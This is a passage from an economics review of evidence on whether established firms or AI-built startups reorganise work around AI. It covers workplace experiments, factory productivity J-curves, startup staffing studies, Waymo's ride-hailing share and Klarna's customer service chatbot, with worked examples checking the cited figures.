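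A better test would give Copilot to whole teams. Dillon and colleagues compared workers who had more colleagues with Copilot with those who had fewer, and found no significant differences in how Copilot affected them. But even in the half with more, only 37 percent of a worker's close colleagues had Copilot on average, which may be too few to change how a team holds its meetings.

The experiment took place in the first year of such tools, when almost no firm had a plan for reorganising work around them. At the time, Copilot could draft a reply or summarise a meeting, whereas agents in late 2026 can carry out much longer pieces of work. The estimated saving on email is therefore out of date, but it is probably still difficult for a worker to change a meeting without their colleagues.

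### New ways of working inside old firms

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company founded in 1999, has tested both a retrofit and a redesigned job in its customer service. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes the retrofit, an experiment that began in January 2024 with 5,940 service workers who had less than a year in the job. Some of them got an extra box on their screens with AI-suggested replies, but they still handled every chat themselves.

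*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an August 2024 experiment in which Alibaba changed the job itself. The experiment covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. In the treated group, an AI agent handled the chats that Alibaba considered suitable for it while a worker supervised, and the workers handled the rest themselves. They were paid for a suitable chat whether they or the agent handled it, so they lost no pay by letting the agent do the work. Alibaba gave the system to all its workers the day after the 17-day experiment ended.

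Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the redesigned claims office, and it happened inside an incumbent. Alibaba went from suggested replies to supervised agents in under seven months, which counts against the idea that established firms always reorganise slowly. But Alibaba is a technology company that could build its own system, and customer chats are easy to separate from the rest of the business. The experiment also assigned individual workers to the new role, so it can't show what happens when a firm rearranges several departments at once.

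A new way of working can also make things worse. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 388 employees of a large American retailer, which *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) identifies as Gap Inc. Everyone had the same AI tool. Employees who had to follow a set procedure for using it in pairs produced far fewer documents, and worse ones, than those who used it as they liked. Other employees learned to treat AI as a partner in thinking, and the best of their documents improved. Farach and colleagues describe both results only as associations.

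The procedure may have been bad, or the pairs may have needed more than one session to get used to it. A firm that tried it for an afternoon would have concluded that reorganising around AI was a mistake. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* also mentions an experiment at Procter & Gamble in which individuals with AI did as well on innovation tasks as teams without it. That result gives a firm a reason to reconsider the size of its teams, but the experiment compared people's performance on a task and didn't reorganise the company.

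### The experiment nobody has run

No experiment has yet offered the same redesign to old and new firms and compared the results. Kim and colleagues studied only startups, and the workplace experiments studied only existing organisations. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026), covered in a later section, compares startups built around AI with other startups. *AI Adoption* (Aristidou, 2025) is a registered trial of ways to get small and medium-sized British businesses to use AI, and it runs until the end of December 2026. It should show whether encouragement works on existing firms, but it aims to increase adoption rather than reorganisation.

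Small firms would be the natural place to start, because researchers could separate the effects of age and size. They could recruit bookkeeping practices with about four employees each, choosing equal numbers of new practices and practices at least fifteen years old. A lottery would then give half of each group the same redesigned workflow and the same help installing it. If the redesign cut labour per client by 40 percent in the new practices and by nearly as much in the old ones, the old ones had mainly lacked information. If it cut labour per client by only 10 percent in the old practices, their habits or existing commitments were probably in the way.

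Another group of old practices could run the redesign in a separate unit with its own staff. If these units did as well as the new practices, the obstacle would be in the old office, and replacing the whole firm would be unnecessary.

Such a trial would be expensive. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) notes that assigning whole teams or offices at random is extremely costly to organise, and that the firms willing to do it tend to be large and rich. Comparing two groups of firms also takes a bigger sample than measuring one overall effect. With equal numbers of old and new firms, the standard error of the difference between their gains is twice that of the overall gain, so equal precision requires four times as many firms. Matching the precision of the trial of 515 startups would take about 2,060 firms, and researchers would have to follow them for much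 longer than ten weeks to give the old firms time to change.

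## Records of established firms that adopted AI

Nobody has randomly assigned old firms to a full redesign, so the best evidence on how AI affects them comes from records of firms that chose to adopt it. The most detailed records cover American factories, where productivity fell at first after adoption, mostly at older businesses.

### The productivity J-curve

Suppose an insurer has 100 staff who handle 1,000 claims a week. For a year, 20 of them stop handling claims to design and test a new claims office, and the other 80 handle 800 a week. Measured productivity falls from 10 claims per worker to 8 because the insurer's output figures don't include the new design, even though everyone works as efficiently as before. When the new office opens, the 100 staff handle 1,300 claims a week, or 13 each. That figure overstates the improvement, because part of the gain is the return on a year of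 design work that the insurer never recorded as an investment.

Economists call this fall and later rise the productivity J-curve. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described it in 2021 as a common pattern with general-purpose technologies. Firms spend money on training and new procedures, but this spending mostly appears as a cost with no matching output.

The fall can also be a real loss. If the 80 remaining staff misdirect files while they learn the new system and handle only 700 claims instead of 800, the firm has handled 100 fewer claims, and better accounting won't change that.

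Commentators also apply the J-curve to whole economies. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that the United States is moving into the curve's "harvest phase". But national productivity can rise for many reasons, so testing the idea requires data on individual firms.

### American factories before language models

McElheran and colleagues ran such a test with confidential Census Bureau data, most recently updated in December 2025. The surveys describe AI use in 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT, for tasks such as inspecting products with cameras, predicting machine failures and forecasting sales. AI was still uncommon in 2021, when 22.8 percent of plants used any, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

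Well-run plants may be more likely to adopt AI, so a simple comparison could make AI look better than it is. The researchers therefore made three comparisons. Each estimate is for a one-standard-deviation increase in an index of AI use.

| Comparison | Loss of productivity |
|---|---|
| Plants in 2021 with similar size, management, equipment and other technology | 1.3% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | 1.9% |
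| Plants whose use of AI depended on whether they had the expertise | 44% |

The last figure comes from a question about what had prevented or delayed AI use. About 12 percent of plant managers named a lack of AI expertise. Plants that didn't name it used slightly more AI, by 0.083 standard deviations. McElheran and colleagues assume that, after adjusting for things like management and workers' education, this answer is related to productivity only through AI. Any remaining gap in productivity between the two groups must then be an effect of AI. Output per worker was about 6 percent lower at the plants that didn't report a lack of expertise (0.064 on a log scale), so the effect is:

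−0.064 / 0.083 = −0.77

This is a loss of about 54 percent. Adjusting for the plants' equipment as well lowers the estimate to the 44 percent in the table, with a 95 percent interval of about 13 to 65 percent.

Dividing by 0.083 multiplies any error by twelve. If something other than AI caused a third of the 6 percent gap, the loss would be 40 percent instead of 54. Differences between plants that the survey didn't capture could have caused part of the gap, since a manager who complains about missing AI expertise has probably looked into AI seriously and may also run a better plant.

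The researchers checked for this in two groups where the answer didn't predict AI use: workshops that make small custom batches, and firms with a single plant. If the answer affects productivity only through AI use, it shouldn't predict productivity in these groups either. The productivity gaps were only 2 percent and 1 percent, but the margins of error are wide enough to include 6 percent.

Even if the 44 percent figure is right, it applies only to about 3 percent of plants, and those plants were much less likely than average to have digitised their information. The losses of 1 to 2 percent better reflect a typical adopter's experience.

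### What older plants gave up

The loss depended heavily on age. In the comparison of the same firms in 2012 and 2017, the estimated effect of AI on productivity is:

0.079 − 0.031 × ln(age of the firm)

By this formula, a 5-year-old firm gains about 3 percent, a 50-year-old firm loses about 4 percent, and the effect turns negative at about 13 years. Crouzet and colleagues found that listed companies start to suffer from a change in working style at close to that age. Every firm in this comparison already existed in 2012, so none was built around the AI of 2017. The comparison also leaves out firms that closed before 2017, which could hide failures among young adopters.

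McElheran and colleagues looked for the cause in how plants were managed. Plants at least 25 years old that adopted more AI also gave up some structured management practices. In particular, fewer ordinary employees reviewed performance figures or knew the plant's production targets. An earlier study they cite, of a car factory, shows why such practices can be valuable. Workers there wrote problems on whiteboards, and managers used the notes to improve the line for everyone.

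An insurer could make the same mistake. Suppose its claims adjusters meet every Friday to compare unusual claims. Once an AI agent handles the ordinary claims, the meeting seems pointless and the insurer cancels it. Without the meeting, nobody notices that one garage has been padding its invoices for months.

The researchers attribute roughly half of the productivity loss at older plants to these abandoned practices, comparing a 32 percent loss from weaker management with a total loss of 68 percent. That share is too high, because percentage losses multiply rather than add. After a 32 percent fall, productivity would have to fall by another 53 percent to end up 68 percent below where it started. The 32 percent figure also depends on an estimate of the value of good management that comes from an experiment in Indian factories.

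These plants seem to have dropped some rules and habits that were still useful, whereas the theories described earlier predict that old firms will keep too many. Claim (a), that incumbents reorganise slowly, is therefore only part of the problem. An incumbent can also reorganise badly, because it has more to lose than a new firm and may not know which of its habits matter.

Plants that adopted AI also held more unfinished goods between stages of production, used more robots and employed fewer people. McElheran and colleagues take this as evidence that the disruption was real and that the productivity loss wasn't just an accounting effect. The loss may have been smaller for the company as a whole than for the adopting plant, since plants without AI did better when other plants in the same company had it.

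### How much they recovered

The researchers then followed the firms from 2017 to 2021. In firms that had used one standard deviation more AI in 2017, employment grew 0.8 percentage points faster, revenue 0.5 points faster and revenue per worker 0.3 points faster.

This recovery of 0.3 percent would make up less than a fifth of the earlier 1.9 percent loss, although the two figures measure productivity differently. Most of the gain went to younger firms. The estimates imply that revenue per worker grew about 1.1 points more at a 5-year-old adopter, but no faster at a 50-year-old one. The oldest firms had therefore gone down the J-curve and not come back up by 2021. They may have needed longer than four years, or the investment may have been a bad one for them.

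These figures include only firms that survived until 2021. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the later growth look better than it was.

### Large listed companies

An earlier study of listed American companies was more favourable to large incumbents. Babina and colleagues (2024) used job records to infer which companies were investing in AI, and found that the growth associated with this investment came mainly from the larger ones. McElheran and colleagues suggest that their own results are worse partly because their data include many smaller businesses that lack the advantages of a big listed company. Size and age may have opposite effects here, as they did in Crouzet and colleagues' study of changes in working style.

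In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read the AI-related passages in the annual reports of 510 large American companies and score each company from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business). The share scoring 5 rose from 3.1 percent in 2022 to 11.4 percent in 2025. Outside technology and finance, it rose from 1.0 to 5.7 percent. None of the insurers scored 5, and 61 percent were still at the pilot stage.

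Across all companies, those in the early stages of AI adoption had profit margins 1 to 3 percentage points lower than those that didn't use AI, and those with deep adoption had margins about 6 points higher. This table gives the estimates for companies outside technology, compared with no AI use and adjusted for lasting differences between companies and for the year.

| Stage of AI use | Profit margin | Revenue per employee |
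|---|---|---|
| Exploring | −1.7 points | −4% |
| Pilots | −2.7 points | −4% |
| Used in production | +2.4 points | −1% |
| Deeply integrated | +12.6 points | No change |

The evidence for both ends of the apparent J-curve in margins is weak. When the researchers compare companies only with others in the same sector and year, the early losses are no longer statistically significant. The 12.6 points come from only 19 companies outside technology that had deeply integrated AI. A few companies can make a large difference in a group that small. When Yu and colleagues left out two companies with unrelated troubles, the apparent stock market value penalty associated with deep adoption fell by nearly half.

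Yu and colleagues describe all of these results as associations. A profitable company can afford to spend more on AI, and a good new chief executive might raise profits and introduce AI at the same time. A company may also invest in AI because it expects demand to grow. One of the researchers' checks uses the previous year's AI score, but this doesn't rule out these explanations.

The scores also depend on what companies choose to write. Netflix gets a 1 every year from 2016 to 2025, although it has long used machine learning to recommend films. Nvidia gets a 5 every year, but it sells the chips that AI runs on, so its score doesn't show that AI has replaced any of its staff.

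Revenue per employee is the more relevant measure of whether AI replaced human work. It should have risen if AI had let these companies do the same work with far fewer people. It didn't, and companies outside technology employed about 20 percent more people when they had deeply integrated AI. Large incumbents may have become more profitable with AI, but through 2025 these data show little sign that they did so by replacing workers on a large scale.

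### Danish workplaces with chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers directly how their jobs had changed, which annual reports don't describe. In late 2024, 25,000 Danes at 7,000 workplaces answered questions about AI chatbots. They worked in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, marketing, software development and teaching. The researchers then linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024.

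Employer support made a large difference to chatbot use. At workplaces that had taken no steps to promote chatbots, 41 percent of workers had tried one for work and 7 percent used one daily. Where the employer encouraged chatbot use, bought a company version and provided training, 93 percent had tried one and 28 percent used one daily.

About 17 percent of chatbot users whose employer had been active had also taken on entirely new tasks, compared with about 8 percent of those whose employer had done nothing. Roughly a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and a quarter involved fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing rules for its use. Most users (85 percent) spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks.

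Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT and ruled out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 2 percent. They also found no change in total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Jobs for young workers declined in several of the occupations studied, but no faster at those workplaces than elsewhere.

This is fairly good evidence that existing workplaces can change how they work within two years. About 43 percent of employers encouraged chatbots, and the chance that a firm did so fell by only 1.4 points for each additional ten years of its age. But most of these changes are much smaller than redesigning a claims office. An adjuster who now checks letters drafted by a chatbot has a new task, but the file still goes through the same five desks.

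Humlum and Vestergaard think that firms are absorbing AI by rearranging tasks and that this may be the low point of a J-curve. The results would look the same if chatbots saved less time than workers believed, or if employers with and without chatbots had cut hiring equally because they expected AI to improve. The data end before AI agents were widely used, so they can't show whether rearranging tasks was a first step towards larger changes.

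### Replacing freelancers first

Spending records suggest that firms may find freelancers easier to replace than employees. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used payments through Ramp, the corporate card company, to study businesses that were hiring freelancers through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022. Three years later, more than half spent nothing on those marketplaces. Over roughly the same period, the share of total spending in the data that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent.

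Stevens then compared firms by how much they had relied on freelancers before ChatGPT. By the third quarter of 2025, the firms that had relied on them most had cut the freelancer share of their spending by 15 percentage points more than those that had relied on them least, and had raised the AI share by 0.8 points more. Stevens concludes that the most reliant firms spent 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelancers, although dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about 5 cents. For firms with the next-highest reliance, the figure was 30 cents.

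These figures don't measure the price of having AI do a freelancer's work. Suppose a firm paid a freelancer $10,000 to build a website in 2022. The site is finished, and in 2025 the firm spends $300 on AI for something else. The calculation would treat this as AI replacing labour at 3 cents on the dollar. Firms that spend unusually heavily on freelancers at one time often spend less later, even without AI. Stevens also notes that the heaviest users' freelancer spending had been even higher in late 2021, which suggests that part of the decline came before ChatGPT. The records also exclude the wages of employees who write the prompts and check the results.

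Still, there are good reasons to expect AI to replace freelancers first. To hire a freelancer, a firm has to describe the task to a stranger, agree on what counts as finished and have somebody check the work. It needs to do mostly the same things to give the task to an AI model. Freelance work comes close to what Branwen calls an "AI-shaped hole", which existing companies supposedly lack. The firm also doesn't have to dismiss anyone, change an approval rule or persuade another department.

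An employee's job is harder to cut than a freelancer's because it usually combines many tasks. If a freelancer writes only product descriptions and AI takes over the writing, the firm has no reason to keep paying for that work. In the Danish study, marketing staff reported some of the largest time savings from chatbots, but their employers didn't reduce their hours.

Other explanations are possible. Freelancers do a lot of writing, translation and coding, which AI does well, and firms short of money tend to cut outside contractors first. Stevens says the data can't show which mechanism is responsible. A better test would follow firms that used both freelancers and employees for the same kind of work. If AI replaced the freelancers years before the employees, the delay would more likely be due to the difficulty of changing the organisation or dismissing people than to the limits of AI.

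Every firm in Stevens's study was already operating in 2021, so if AI did replace these freelancers, established firms made the switch and no new firms were needed. But freelancer marketplaces always received less than 1 percent of total spending. An insurer might have more to gain if it already sends its damage photographs to an outside company for assessment. It could give that work to an AI agent without changing its own five desks, but the claim would still wait at each one.

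## Records of firms founded since generative AI

Anyone who has started a firm since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could design it around AI from the first day, whereas the firms in the last section had to fit AI into work they were already doing. Three large American studies from 2026 examine how these startups are staffed and whether people are founding more of them. The studies' data on workers, funding and numbers of firms aren't enough to show whether startups are taking work from older competitors.

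### How AI startups are staffed

In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning compared AI startups with other startups of about the same age. Their main sample is the companies that went through Y Combinator, a startup accelerator in Silicon Valley, from 2020 to 2024. *The Rise of the AI Native Firm*, Buteau's summary of the paper, reports that 990 of the 2,891 companies had tagged themselves as AI startups and the other 1,901 were the comparison group. Kim and Koning took January 2025 staff numbers from Revelio Labs, which compiles them from LinkedIn profiles.

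AI startups employed about 13 people on average, compared with 42 at non-AI startups, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* Much of that gap disappears among startups in the same industry and cohort.

| | AI startups compared with similar non-AI startups |
|---|---|
| Employees | 25% fewer |
| Engineers' share of staff | 13% higher |
| Managers' share | About 15% lower |
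| Entry-level workers' share | About 15% lower |
| Hierarchy | Half a seniority level flatter |
| Valuation | About the same |

Kim and Koning repeated the comparison on a broader sample of venture-backed startups and found that the AI startups were only 12 percent smaller. These companies had no tags, so a model predicted from each company's description whether it was an AI startup. Given one AI startup and one other startup, the model would 81 percent of the time rate the AI startup as the more likely of the two to be an AI company. Its mistakes put some companies in the wrong group, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. But the gap may also have been larger at Y Combinator because its companies are unusual.

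AI startups may be small partly because of whom they hire. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* reports that they have a 20 percent higher share of senior workers and that their staff are especially likely to come from elite universities. A startup that investors are eager to fund can afford to hire a few expensive people, while another would hire more people at lower salaries. Kim and Koning describe their findings as correlations.

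The flatter hierarchies are weaker evidence of a new kind of organisation, since a firm with fewer people needs fewer levels anyway. Established firms may be getting flatter too. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,100 public firms that cut management layers after adopting AI.

### AI in the work and AI in the product

Kim and Koning distinguish two ways AI can change a firm. In the process channel, employees use AI tools to do their jobs. In the product channel, the firm builds AI into what it sells, so software does for customers what the firm's staff would once have done. A design agency needs more designers as it takes on more clients, even if all its designers use AI. Gamma's customers make their presentations with its software, so Gamma can add customers without adding designers.

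Only building AI into products was linked to smaller firms. Startups that did this had about 10 fewer employees than comparable ones. The gap was largest in services, including healthcare and media, where AI startups had about 30 percent of the staff of their peers. AI startups' job advertisements also named tools such as the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot 2.6 times as often as other startups' did, but mentioning them didn't predict smaller teams.

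This fits the idea that giving workers AI assistants changes little unless the firm also changes how it works. But job advertisements are a poor measure of which tools people use. By January 2025, many non-AI startups probably used coding assistants without mentioning them in their advertisements. If both groups used the assistants, comparing the groups would not show any effect the assistants had.

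The product channel also makes it harder to apply these results to incumbents. A startup that sells incumbent insurers an AI agent for handling claims has AI in its product and needs few staff, but it helps those insurers cut their own claims staff. A new insurer that uses such an agent for its own policyholders competes with the incumbents. Both startups could count as AI-native, but only the new insurer could displace incumbents.

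### Why a valuation is not output

If AI startups have the same valuations as other startups but fewer employees, their valuation per employee is higher. Kim and Koning suggest that each employee therefore creates more value. However, a valuation is what investors think a firm's future is worth, and it can be high before the firm has produced much.

Suppose investors value two new insurers at $30 million each. One has 30 employees and handles 6,000 claims a month. The other has 15 employees and handles 2,000, but its investors expect AI to make it grow faster. The second has twice the valuation per employee, $2 million against $1 million, but handles fewer claims per employee, about 133 a month against 200.

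HCAMag reports that valuation per employee was 76 percent higher for AI startups in the broader sample. Having 12 percent fewer employees would raise it by only 14 percent if valuations were equal. Most of the gap must therefore come from other factors, such as higher valuations or differences between startups with known valuations and the rest. Investors' enthusiasm for AI could explain much of it.

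### More new firms, and smaller ones

*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found that after generative AI became widely available in late 2022, the number of new firms rose over 20 percent more in industries with above-median exposure to AI than in those below the median. The paper measured each industry's exposure from its mix of occupations and from the work tasks that people brought to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in December 2024.

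More than half of all industries had no measurable exposure, so this roughly compares industries with some exposure to industries with none. It also measures the difference between the changes in the two groups, not the rise in the exposed group alone. If the number of new firms rose by 10 percent in the exposed industries and fell by 8 percent in the others, the difference would be about 20 percent.

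Applications for the tax number that American employers need rose 3.8 percent more in exposed sectors, or 5.5 percent more for corporations, a much smaller difference. These data divide the economy into only about twenty sectors, which would blur the effect, and many applicants never open a business. Both sources suggest that AI has encouraged people to start firms, but the 20 percent estimate is less certain than the direction of the effect.

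Bena and colleagues use "AI-native" more narrowly than Kim and Koning do, to mean startups whose products depend on generative AI. They call a startup "AI-enabled" if it uses generative AI in its own operations, and a startup can be both. A new insurer that sold ordinary policies and used AI agents to settle claims would be AI-enabled but not AI-native, even though it is the kind of firm that the claim about new firms describes.

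Among startups founded in 2023 or later that had informative websites, 42.8 percent were AI-native in this sense. Only 1.3 percent of all AI-native startups built core models or infrastructure, and about 95 percent relied at least partly on other companies' AI. Their older competitors can usually rent the same models, so any advantage these startups have must come from how they use the models.

The extra firms were small for their industry, and the number of larger entrants didn't change. In a separate sample of startups matched with LinkedIn profiles, those in exposed fields had nearly 25 percent fewer employees at the end of their first year. The average startup in that sample had 4.6 employees, so the difference is about one person. The similarity to Kim and Koning's 25 percent is a coincidence, since they compared AI startups with non-AI startups rather than startups in more and less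 exposed fields.

Software developers also rose from 6.6 to 11.3 percent of startups' employees, while the shares of chief executives, marketing managers and general operations managers fell. Those shares may have fallen simply because a founder working alone has fewer people to manage.

Census records show that employment in firms less than two years old rose 7.4 percent more in exposed industries, and average earnings in those firms rose about 5 percent more. Employment in older firms showed no significant change. Bena and colleagues conclude that new firms can make up for some of the jobs that AI eliminates elsewhere.

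Very young firms employ few people, so small job cuts at older firms could cancel out their growth. Suppose very young firms employ 2,000 of an industry's 100,000 workers. A rise of 7.4 percent adds 148 jobs, and older firms would cancel that by cutting about 0.15 percent of theirs. A study of this kind could easily miss a cut that small. The figures are good evidence that new firms created jobs, but they don't establish that total employment rose.

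### Startups that were already running when ChatGPT arrived

*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021. These firms were young and had 11 employees on average, but they were incumbents when it came to generative AI because they had already hired people and divided up the work. They had to fit AI into the existing arrangement or reorganise.

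Exposure here is the share of a startup's tasks that generative AI could do, judged by its employees' occupations just before ChatGPT's release. The estimated effect on employment up to August 2025 is:

e^(−0.078 × exposure) − 1

For a fully exposed startup (an exposure of 1), this is a 7.5 percent fall in employment, which the paper's introduction rounds to 8. Hardly any startup is close to fully exposed, because the average exposure is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.10. At the average exposure, the fall is 2.4 percent. Gupta and colleagues put it at 3.1 percent for the median startup, but they use a median exposure of 0.405, while their data summary gives 0.31.

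The cuts fell mainly on junior staff and on people who carried out work rather than managed it. Most of the decline came from people leaving, and hiring hardly changed. More of those who left were out of work for at least six months, and many moved to lower-paid jobs that were less exposed to AI.

At full exposure, employment fell by about 19 percent in startups whose founders had computer science degrees, compared with 3 to 5 percent in those with non-technical founders. Neither earlier founding experience nor venture funding made a clear difference. Knowing where AI could be useful may have been the limiting factor, as it seems to have been in the *Mapping AI into Production* experiment with 515 startups.

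Gupta and colleagues also compared 464,877 firms of all ages. At full exposure, employment fell by about 12 percent in firms aged one to five. The decline was smaller in older firms, and employment rose slightly in those aged 25 or more, though old firms with over 1,000 employees cut employment by about 3 percent. This is some of the better evidence for claim (a), that incumbents reorganise slowly, because it uses the same method for young and old firms. But startups can shed staff more easily, and their employees tend to care less about job security, so they may have cut jobs faster without reorganising any better.

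The timing is a reason for caution, because employment began to fall within about a quarter of ChatGPT's release, when the model could draft text and short pieces of code but could hardly take over a job. Many technology companies were also laying people off that winter for other reasons. But the decline remains when Gupta and colleagues leave out technology occupations, technology industries or states with large technology sectors, so those layoffs probably don't explain all of it.

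Output seems to have risen while employment fell. At full exposure, contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, rose by 64 percent. A startup's chance of having sales in the top fifth rose by about 25 percent, and its chance of raising a round of venture capital rose by 21 percent. GitHub contributions are a doubtful measure of output in this period because AI makes it easy to produce more code, whether or not anyone needs it. The sales figures are better evidence, although they cover fewer than half of the startups.

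New startups made up for the lost jobs. In more exposed markets (a market is one industry in one state), the number of new startups rose by 6 percent and their employment by about 5 percent. Total startup employment was 0.5 percent lower, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Elena Simintzi, one of the researchers, sums up the result as "not more jobs, but more firms" in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI Is Changing How Startups Scale* (2026).

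### Why the two sets of figures differ

Bena and colleagues found a rise in new firms more than three times as large as the one Gupta and colleagues found, and Bena's group is more optimistic about jobs.

| | Bena and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New firms counted | All new firms with a single location | Startups in databases that venture investors use |
| Number of new firms | 20% more | 6% more |
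| Size of new firms | 25% smaller | 7% smaller |
| Employment in new firms | 7.4% more | 5% more |
| Employment in existing firms | No significant change | 2 to 3% less in a typical startup |

The gap in new firms exists partly because the studies count different things. A bookkeeper who starts a practice at home could appear in the first count but probably not in the second, which covers firms that might attract venture capital. AI may encourage small practices more than venture-backed startups, which always had enough software skills.

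The two studies also use different comparison groups. Bena and colleagues mostly compare exposed industries with unexposed ones. Nearly all the startups that Gupta and colleagues study have some exposed tasks, even in the less exposed markets. If AI encourages entry in both the more and the less exposed markets, their comparison measures only the difference between the two effects.

Both studies find more jobs in new firms, though Gupta and colleagues find a net change near zero because they also count the jobs lost at existing startups. Their total excludes firms that aren't startups, so it can't show how employment changed across a whole industry.

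The figures within each study shouldn't be multiplied either. If there were 20 percent more new firms and each was 25 percent smaller, they would employ 10 percent fewer people (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9). Bena and colleagues report a rise because the three figures come from three datasets covering different firms.

### Whether customers are moving

All of these results could be true even if no incumbent had lost a customer. Claim (c), that large-scale replacement happens only as entrants displace incumbents, requires entrants to take market share from incumbents. The three studies provide no direct evidence that firms founded since ChatGPT have done so in any industry outside software. An increase in startups wouldn't establish this, because many startups sell to incumbents or serve people who previously bought nothing.

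Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, competes with Uber and Lyft, which rely mostly on human drivers. Donnelly (2025), in *Waymo and Lyft now have the same market share in San Francisco*, reports estimated market shares for rides that began and ended inside Waymo's service area. Between August 2023 and the end of 2024, Uber's share fell from 66 to 55 percent and Lyft's from 34 to 22 percent, while Waymo's rose to match Lyft's.

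Later estimates come from YipitData, a market research company. The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) quotes a Waymo share of 27 percent in San Francisco. Darth Sahara's *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (2026) reports 15 percent of the value of bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles in June 2026, and 16 percent in Phoenix. Waymo had expanded its service area, so the estimates cover different territory and don't show that its share fell by almost half in a year. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports that Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there.

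A new firm can also gain market share without taking any business from incumbents. Suppose Uber and Lyft provide 100 rides and Waymo adds 18 for people who would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home. Waymo then has 15 percent of the market, even though Uber and Lyft drivers have not lost any rides.

Evidence on how Waymo's customers travelled before is mixed. Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* reports that Uber customers were spending 7.5 percent less on Uber four quarters after their first Waymo ride. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what other Uber customers did. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compares the two groups in three markets. Uber trips fell by 13.8 percent among people who had started using Waymo and by 13.2 percent among those who never had. The new Waymo users took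 about 2.6 fewer Uber trips over six months but about five more with Waymo or Lyft. The sample included only 268 new Waymo users, and they were already unusually heavy Uber users, so more typical customers may behave differently.

Drivers may still be losing work. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports data from the analytics company Gridwise showing that Los Angeles drivers have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The decline could have other causes, such as weaker demand.

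Ride-hailing offers some support for claim (c), since Waymo, a newcomer that needs no drivers, has won a visible share of the market in several cities. But Waymo grew out of a Google project that began in 2009, long before ChatGPT, and its rich parent paid for years of development. It is less like a new firm than like a separate unit of an old company entering someone else's industry. Uber's problem also differed from an old insurer's, because Uber needed self-driving cars to replace its drivers and couldn't have done it by rearranging its approvals.

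Waymo has also relied on an incumbent's customers. In Austin and Atlanta, people book its cars through Uber's app. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026), Waymo plans to end that arrangement in January 2028 and take bookings through its own app. A new insurer could likewise start by settling claims for an established one, then sell its own policies once enough people knew its name.

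## Cases of rebuilding, buying and founding firms around AI

Average figures rarely show which jobs a firm gave to AI or who did the rest of the work. Individual cases sometimes do, but most information about them comes from companies that had shares, software or subscriptions to sell.

### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, was almost twenty years old when it introduced a customer service chatbot built with OpenAI. In February 2024 it announced that the chatbot was doing the work of 700 agents. Klarna outsourced its customer service, so its own employees had never done most of this work (Fortune, 2024).

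Klarna's chatbot answered simple questions, such as whether a payment had arrived, and people dealt with the rest. According to Klarna figures reported by CX Dive (2025), the chatbot handled two-thirds of enquiries, response times improved by 82 percent and repeat problems fell by 25 percent. By November 2025, Klarna said, the chatbot was doing the work of 853 human agents and had saved $60 million.

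Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that the company's chatbot handled 1.3 million enquiries a month, which used to take about 800 people. This kind of count can exaggerate the saving if the chatbot takes the easier enquiries. Suppose a company gets 600 easy enquiries a day that take 4 minutes each and 300 hard ones that take 12. If each agent works 400 minutes a day, the company needs 15 agents, who average 60 enquiries each. A chatbot that takes all the easy enquiries appears to do the work of 10 agents (600 / 60), but it saves only 2,400 minutes, or the work of 6 agents.

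In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost when organising customer service, which led to "lower quality". Klarna started recruiting people again, but Fortune (2025) reports that these were freelance agents and that the company still didn't replace other employees who left. Some of the agents were Klarna customers, who could sign on for a while, much as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski denied that Klarna was retreating from AI. The chatbot kept its share of the work, and Klarna added people for the harder conversations.

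Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had "overpivoted" to cutting costs. Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with human agents. Both could be right if customers with easy questions are happy with the chatbot and those with unusual problems are not. Leggett also noted that Klarna made the cuts while preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in September 2025.

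Klarna's financial accounts are more useful than either side's description. This table uses figures from CX Dive's report, with 2024 revenue and user numbers calculated from the growth rates.

| | Third quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service and operations | $42 million | $50 million |
| Revenue | About $717 million | $903 million |
| Active users | About 86 million | 114 million |
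| Service cost per $100 of revenue | $5.86 | $5.54 |
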